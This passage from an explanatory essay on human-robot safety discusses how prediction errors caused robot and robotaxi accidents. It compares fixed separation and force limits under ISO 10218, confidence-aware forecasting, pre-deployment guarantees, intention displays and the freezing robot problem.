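| Harm involving a tool | 9 |
| Person startled by the robot | 8 |
| Instability while carrying something together | 8 |
| Control or power fault | 7 |
| Mishap when stopping or restarting | 6 |

A wrong expectation about the partner could plausibly contribute to handover injuries, walking conflicts, startled reactions, shared-carrying mishaps and stop-and-restart mishaps. These types account for 43 events, about a third of the total. Many of them will have had other causes, such as a slipping grip. A wrong expectation may also have contributed to some of the arm strikes.

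Wen also recorded 241 warning signs before the accidents. Of these, 29 per cent were problems with movement and balance, 23 per cent were problems with handling objects, and 15 per cent were human behaviour, such as reaching in quickly or looking away. For humanoids, staying upright and holding on to things looks like a bigger problem than predicting people. In about 73 per cent of the accidents, two or more warning signs overlapped within a window of 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, which leaves a robot very little time to revise its estimate of what a person is doing.

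These numbers are not accident rates. Wen gathered the events from 48 research papers, 15 public reports of industrial demonstrations and 63 online videos. Wen and a paid annotator labelled the events separately and agreed closely, but the sample is a poor guide to what happens in workplaces. Wen preferred videos from sources such as manufacturers and laboratories, which have little reason to publish footage of someone getting hurt. The sample may also contain too many falls, because a robot falling over is more noticeable on video than one reaching for the same box as a worker.

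A better partner model would not help a robot that cannot detect how close it is to someone. Wang, Xu and Huang (2026), in *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration*, showed short simulated clips to three AI models that interpret images. The models had to classify the robot as safe, touching something or touching a person, and in a second task predict whether a collision was about to happen. The best score on either task was 56 per cent, on a measure that penalises both missed collisions and false alarms, while a human expert scored 74 per cent.

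When given ordinary colour images from cameras on the robot's arm and the person's head, GPT-5.5 warned of a collision in 77 per cent of the near misses, where no contact followed. A robot that stopped at every false warning would be hard to work with, and its owner might turn the warnings off. These errors were failures of perception, though newer models may do better.

Such failures also occur in real vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes a fault that could make a Zoox vehicle lose track of a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user close beside it, mainly when the vehicle was not moving. The software could then no longer predict what that person would do.

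### From cooking games to injuries

Few, if any, of these incidents involved an agent trained by self-play. Uber's software relied partly on goals that its designers had assigned to each class of object, and the chess robot seems to have followed a fixed routine. Experiments in cooking games show that self-play agents can form expectations that people don't meet, and the incidents show that machines with wrong expectations can hit people. The risk that self-play agents could injure people in this way is an inference from these two findings, because no documented injury connects them.

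The inference is reasonable because the crossing calculation doesn't depend on where the 99.5 per cent came from. An agent trained by self-play may never calculate such a number, but it still acts as if its partner will do what its copies did. The closest evidence comes from simulated driving experiments by Cornelisse and colleagues, in which self-play without human data led to more severe at-fault collisions with replayed cars.

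The Tempe crash also shows that the alternatives to self-play have weaknesses. The designers' assumptions about pedestrians did not include someone crossing in the middle of a road. An agent trained in a simulator where people crossed anywhere might have learned to expect this, but only if someone had thought to include such people.

According to NHTSA's document, the Cruise crash was the only such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns, a far better record than the 99 per cent needed in the crossing example. One event is too few to establish a rate, though, and this result is consistent with a true rate as high as about one in 26,000. A fleet of 1,000 cars each making 20 such turns a day would have a crash of this kind about once every six days at the observed rate, and more than once every two days at the higher one.

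Nobody was hurt in the two cases where a wrong prediction was the main fault, the Google car's collision with a bus and the Zoox crash of April 2025. In Tempe, the woman died after a prediction was wrong and every safeguard behind it failed. The chess robot apparently had no safeguard that could detect a finger and let go, so a boy who moved a few seconds too early suffered a broken bone.

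## Whether safety should depend on predicting people

A machine that predicts people will sometimes be wrong, and its designers have to decide how to keep a wrong prediction from injuring someone. Some engineers set limits on distance, speed and force that are meant to hold whatever a person does. Others still use predictions but make the machine act more cautiously when those predictions start to fail. A third group tries to help people predict the machine.

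### Leaving enough room to stop

Supporters of fixed limits argue that a robot can operate safely without predicting what someone intends, as long as its limits account for how close the person is and how fast people can move. Many factories already rely on this principle. ISO 10218-2 (ISO, 2025), the revised international safety standard for industrial robot cells, sets out the rules. It includes most of ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification for robots that share space with workers.

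One method in the standard, speed and separation monitoring, stops the robot before anyone can reach it. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells in which a laser scanner monitors a protective field around the robot and a larger warning field around that. The robot slows as someone crosses the warning field and stops if they enter the protective field.

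The protective field has to be large enough for the robot to stop in time. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the formulas for this distance are now in a binding annex of the standard. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) gives the calculation, which amounts to:

protective distance = *v*ₕ(*t*ᵣ + *t*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*t*ᵣ + *b* + *m*

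Here *v*ₕ is the person's speed and *v*ᵣ the robot's. The robot takes time *t*ᵣ to react and *t*ₛ to stop, and travels a distance *b* while braking. The margin *m* covers sensor errors and how far a hand can reach into the field before the sensor detects it. Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot moving at 1 metre per second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react, then 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop, and the margin is 0.2 metres. The distance is

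1.6 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 1.09 metres.

The formula assumes that the person walks straight at the robot, so it doesn't require a guess about where they are going. But it still depends on one prediction about people, their top speed. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) notes that a related standard fixes this at 1.6 metres per second for walking and 2 metres per second for a reaching hand. If a person ran at 4 metres per second, the required distance in the example would be 2.05 metres. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) uses a lower speed than the standard, 0.8 metres per second, because the workspace is small. At that speed, the distance in the example would fall to 0.77 metres.

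The robot's own performance also changes with wear, heat and load. In an example from *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), slower reactions, weaker brakes and greater sensor uncertainty raise the required distance from about 1.90 metres to 2.86 metres. A robot that kept 2 metres away would have been safe before these changes but would now be 0.86 metres too close.

### The cost of keeping away

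A robot can slow down gradually instead of stopping at a fixed line. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, give a standard formula for the highest speed from which a robot can still stop in time. With their settings, which include a person approaching at 1.6 metres per second and a final gap of 0.25 metres, it gives these limits:

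| Distance to the person | Highest speed towards them |
|---|---|
| 0.49 m or less | 0 |
| 0.75 m | 0.31 m/s |
| 1 m | 0.56 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.02 m/s |
| 2 m | 1.41 m/s |

In a simulation of about four hours with recorded human movements, a robot arm that followed this rule and never left its path completed 41 rounds of its task. An arm that could swerve around the person completed 994. Part of the gain came from better prediction, because the second arm used the person's measured acceleration to predict how close they would come. But it strayed a long way from its path, and Parma and colleagues warn that an arm swerving like this can hit fixed equipment or confuse the worker.

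The added production time can be much lower. The system in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* recalculates its stop zone ten times a second and shrinks it when the robot slows down. This monitoring added 11 per cent to production time.

### Making contact harmless

Power and force limiting, another method in the standard, allows a robot to touch people but limits how hard it can hit them. The calculation treats the body part as a spring. Let *F* be the largest force it can take before the contact becomes painful and *k* its stiffness. *M* is the robot's effective mass at the point of contact, and *h* is that of the body part. The highest safe speed is

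*v* = *F* / √(*k* × *Mh* / (*M* + *h*))

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *F* is 100 newtons, *k* is 50,000 newtons per metre, *M* is 6 kilograms and *h* is 2 kilograms. The robot may then move at up to 0.37 metres per second. If a table behind the body part stops it from recoiling, *h* is effectively infinite, and the limit falls to 0.18 metres per second.

Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, criticise the standard for omitting this trapped case from its formula. The standard sets lower force limits for sustained contact than for brief impacts, but its formula assumes that the body part can recoil. Zanella and colleagues conclude that the formula may underestimate the danger of trapping, especially for the neck, hands and arms.

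The force limits also rest on narrow evidence. Many come from tests in which researchers pressed slowly on 29 parts of the body in 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt. The safe speed depends on the area of contact, so an arm that is safe with a rounded gripper may be dangerous with a screwdriver at the same speed. This is one reason the 2025 standard avoids the term "collaborative robot" and uses "collaborative" only for a complete application, including the tool and the task.

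A robot that cannot detect which body part it might hit must move slowly enough to be safe in the worst case, usually a blow to the face. Zanella and colleagues calculate that this limits one common research arm to 0.10 to 0.15 metres per second. If the robot could reliably detect that it would only touch someone's chest or arm, and that the person could recoil, it could safely move more than ten times as fast. Fixed limits therefore give manufacturers a strong commercial reason to track people and predict their movements.

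The standard covers workplaces where the operators are adults and the public is either excluded or given restricted access. It doesn't cover a family kitchen, and its pain tests offer little guidance on what would hurt a child's finger.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires manufacturers to prevent dangerous contact in spaces that people share with machines, and to consider the psychological stress that working with a machine can cause. Where relevant, machines with self-evolving behaviour must also communicate their planned actions to operators in a way the operators can understand. If a self-evolving machine-learning system performs a safety function, an independent body has to assess it, so a manufacturer can use learned predictions for safety but cannot decide alone whether they are good enough.

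### Forecasts that widen when they fail

Robots could work faster near people if they could predict where people will go, as long as they notice when the predictions stop working. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, designed such a system for a small drone flying in a room where someone is walking. It repeats these steps:

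1. The drone assumes that the person is walking to a known place and prefers short routes. It gives each possible step a probability proportional to exp(β × *Q*), where *Q* is higher for steps that lead to shorter routes. A high β means that the drone strongly expects the direct route. At β = 0, it considers every step equally likely.
2. It holds a belief over about ten values of β. After each observed step, it uses Bayes' rule to favour the values that made that step likely.
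3. It uses this belief to forecast the probability that the person will be at each place at each future moment.
4. It rejects any flight path that has more than a 1 per cent chance of collision at any moment, after allowing for the furthest it could drift off course.

Suppose a sidestep has a probability of 0.1 per cent under a confident setting and 50 per cent under an unsure one (the numbers are invented). If the drone assigns a 99 per cent probability to the confident setting being right, the overall probability of a sidestep is about 0.6 per cent. That is below the limit, so the drone can plan to fly past on that side. If the person then sidesteps once, the probability that the confident setting is right falls to 17 per cent, and the probability of another sidestep rises to 42 per cent. The drone then has to keep further away, even though it has no information about why the person moved.

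This avoids a weakness of type-based inference, in which an agent can become confident in the best-fitting type even when none fits well. A low β works like an extra type for people who match none of the others. The drone also gives less weight to older observations, so its confidence can recover.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to three versions of a simulated drone. One adjusted its confidence in its predictions, and the other two had fixed high or low confidence. In one test, people walked round a coffee spill that the drone did not know about. The adjusting version almost always kept a safe distance, stayed further from people than the other two, and reached its goal sooner. When people walked to a destination missing from the drone's model, all three versions kept similar distances, but the adjusting version was several seconds faster.

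The method assumes that people will not react to the drone, and the people in the recordings had no chance to. It also covers only one person at a time. The 1 per cent limit applies to the riskiest moment of a flight path, so the risk over the whole path can be higher. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the estimate optimistic, and rely on the drone to replan as it learns more. That may be reasonable for a light drone, but a car that accepted a 1 per cent risk of collision at every junction could average one collision per hundred junctions.

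### A guarantee before work begins

Confidence-aware prediction responds to mistakes during an encounter. Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues (2025), in *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, instead check an agent's policies before it starts work. In Seldonian learning, a designer defines an unwanted behaviour, and the algorithm returns a policy only if the data show with a chosen level of confidence that the policy keeps this behaviour within a set limit. For ad hoc teamwork, the method works as follows:

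1. Record many games that the agent has played with its teammates, and draw up a list of candidate policies.
2. Use some of the games to estimate how the task works and which of several known types each teammate belongs to.
3. Use the other games to estimate how well each candidate would avoid the unwanted behaviour. Recorded actions count for more if the candidate is more likely to choose them than the policy that played the game. For example, an action counts double if the candidate would choose it with probability 0.8 and the old policy chose it with probability 0.4.
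4. Lower each estimate by a margin that allows for the limited data, and discard the candidates that no longer meet the limit.
5. Return the remaining candidate with the highest expected reward, or "no solution" if none remains.

The guarantee holds even if the agent misidentifies its teammates' types. Because the old policy's probabilities are known, a wrong guess doesn't bias the estimates. It only makes them less precise, so the method needs more data.

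The guarantee assumes that teammates behave the same way after the recordings as during them, and that their choices in a given situation don't depend on the agent's policy. A worker who learns that a robot always gives way, and stops looking out for it, breaks both assumptions. The guarantee also limits only the average, so a robot could meet a limit of one collision per thousand shifts and still injure someone on its first day.

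In a simple coordination game, the method never returned a policy that broke the limit, while picking the candidate with the highest estimated reward did so 10 to 25 per cent of the time. In two larger games, the method needed about 5,000 recorded games before it regularly returned a policy. "No solution" is a useful answer from a safety system, but a family is unlikely to record thousands of dinners before letting a robot help. All the teammates followed scripts, and the limits concerned agreement between players or the score, not injuries.

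### Showing people what the machine will do

A machine can also help people avoid colliding with it by making its plans easier to read. One way is to use legible motion, such as reaching wide for a cup, though this can make the robot less predictable. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, recommend that a robot become more predictable as it becomes less certain, and that its fallback behaviour be simple enough for people to recognise.

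A display can show a machine's next moves without changing the machine's behaviour. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, tried such a display in Overcooked with a self-play agent and a Fictitious Co-Play agent. They trained a separate network to predict each agent's next three actions from its recent behaviour, and showed the predictions to the human player as arrows and icons. The network needs no access to the agent's inner workings, so it could work with agents that cannot produce explanations.

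Eighty-seven people took part in three groups. One group saw the network's predictions, one saw random predictions and one saw none. Each person played ten 80-second games. With both agents, the network's predictions significantly raised scores in four of the five kitchens. The exception was a kitchen where the two cooks could divide the work so that their paths hardly crossed. Players who saw the network's predictions also felt better able to tell what the agent intended. Random predictions brought no such benefit, so the gain didn't come just from having something extra on the screen.

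This is good evidence that people can use such information, and that some of their trouble with self-play agents comes from not knowing what the agents will do next. It is weaker evidence for safety, because the predictions were sometimes wrong. In games with people, the network correctly predicted 60 to 82 per cent of the self-play agent's actions and 77 to 87 per cent of the other agent's. It was less accurate with people than with simulated partners in eight of ten comparisons. Someone who trusts the arrows could step into the robot's path when the arrows are wrong.

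The warning also covered only 0.6 seconds (three actions at five steps a second), in which a person walks about a metre. A robot could show its plans further ahead, but they would change more often. Any display works only for people who look at it and understand it, which rules out many children and anyone with their back turned.

### The freezing robot problem

The main objection to pure caution is that a robot planning for everything people might do may be unable to move. Trautman and Krause call this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot* (2010). Once a crowd becomes complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops.

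The area a robot has to avoid grows quickly. A person who might walk in any direction at 1.6 metres per second could be anywhere within 3.2 metres after two seconds. That circle covers 32 square metres, so one person could block a large room.

*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where everyone else will go, unless it also models how they cooperate. A dense crowd may have no gap wide enough for a robot, but people step aside when someone approaches. A planner that treats their paths as fixed doesn't account for the space they would make as the robot approached.

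Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested this reply in a university cafeteria at lunchtime. Over about three months, they completed 488 runs in which a wheeled robot had to travel six metres through the crowd. The robot's best planner predicted its path and the people's paths together, assuming that everyone would help avoid collisions. In crowds of about one person per square metre, this planner did about as well as a human operator steering the robot. A planner that did not model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A third planner, which only reacted to nearby obstacles, failed in crowds of more than 0.55 people per square metre.

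The experiment shows that ignoring cooperation can make a robot both slower and less safe. But people had to notice the robot before they could make room for it, and at first they hardly noticed it. Trautman and colleagues gave it a head, a sun hat and a body about the size of a human torso, and people then responded well. For safety, an operator stayed within a few metres of the robot, which probably affected how the crowd behaved.

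If a robot relies on people to cooperate, its safety again depends on predicting them correctly. Google's car in Mountain View also predicted that a bus would make room. A slow cafeteria robot can choose a path that requires people to step aside, because it can still stop if they don't. But cooperation may not always be necessary. *Frozone* (2020) presents a method meant to reduce freezing without assuming cooperation, in crowds of up to one person per square metre.

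### Which accidents each approach might have prevented

Force limits would probably have protected the boy whose finger the chess robot broke, if the designers had set them low enough for a child's trapped finger. A protective distance would have worked less well, because a seated player is always within about a metre of the board, so the robot could never have moved.

In Tempe, a rule to slow down whenever something near the lane had an uncertain path could have saved the woman, because the sensors detected her in time for the car to stop. Such a rule would also have caused many of the false alarms Uber was trying to avoid. Confidence-aware prediction might have helped too, since the software's forecasts were repeatedly wrong. But it would have had to keep a record of those errors each time the software reclassified her, which Uber's design did not do.

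The Zoox crash of April 2025 is the clearest case for confidence-aware prediction, because the robotaxi's prediction was overconfident. But forecasting a wider range of outcomes would have helped only if the robotaxi had detected signs that its prediction might be wrong early enough to brake.

Clearer signals, such as a light that stayed red until the robot had finished its turn, might have helped the boy at the chessboard. They would have done little for the woman in Tempe, because the car had no planned stop to signal.

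### When stopping is dangerous

Fixed limits work best when a stopped machine is harmless. A stopped factory arm usually is harmless, but a car that brakes hard may be hit from behind. The Cruise robotaxi was hit after it braked in the middle of a turn.

Suppose a pedestrian may step in front of a car, and hitting them would be ten times as bad as being hit from behind (the numbers here are invented). If braking hard carries a 5 per cent chance of a rear collision, the car should do so only if the chance that it would otherwise hit the pedestrian is above 0.5 per cent. To make that choice, it has to predict both the pedestrian and the driver behind. Slowing gently as soon as its predictions become uncertain makes the choice easier, because it leaves more time to stop and gives the driver behind some warning.

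Humanoid robots have a similar problem because they need power to stay upright. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* notes that a humanoid's stopping time depends on how it is balancing and where it is in its stride, and that the robot may be walking towards the person. If the robot in the earlier calculation took 1 second and 0.5 metres to stop, the protective distance would rise from 1.09 to 2.56 metres. The robot could hardly move in many home kitchens while anyone was in the room.
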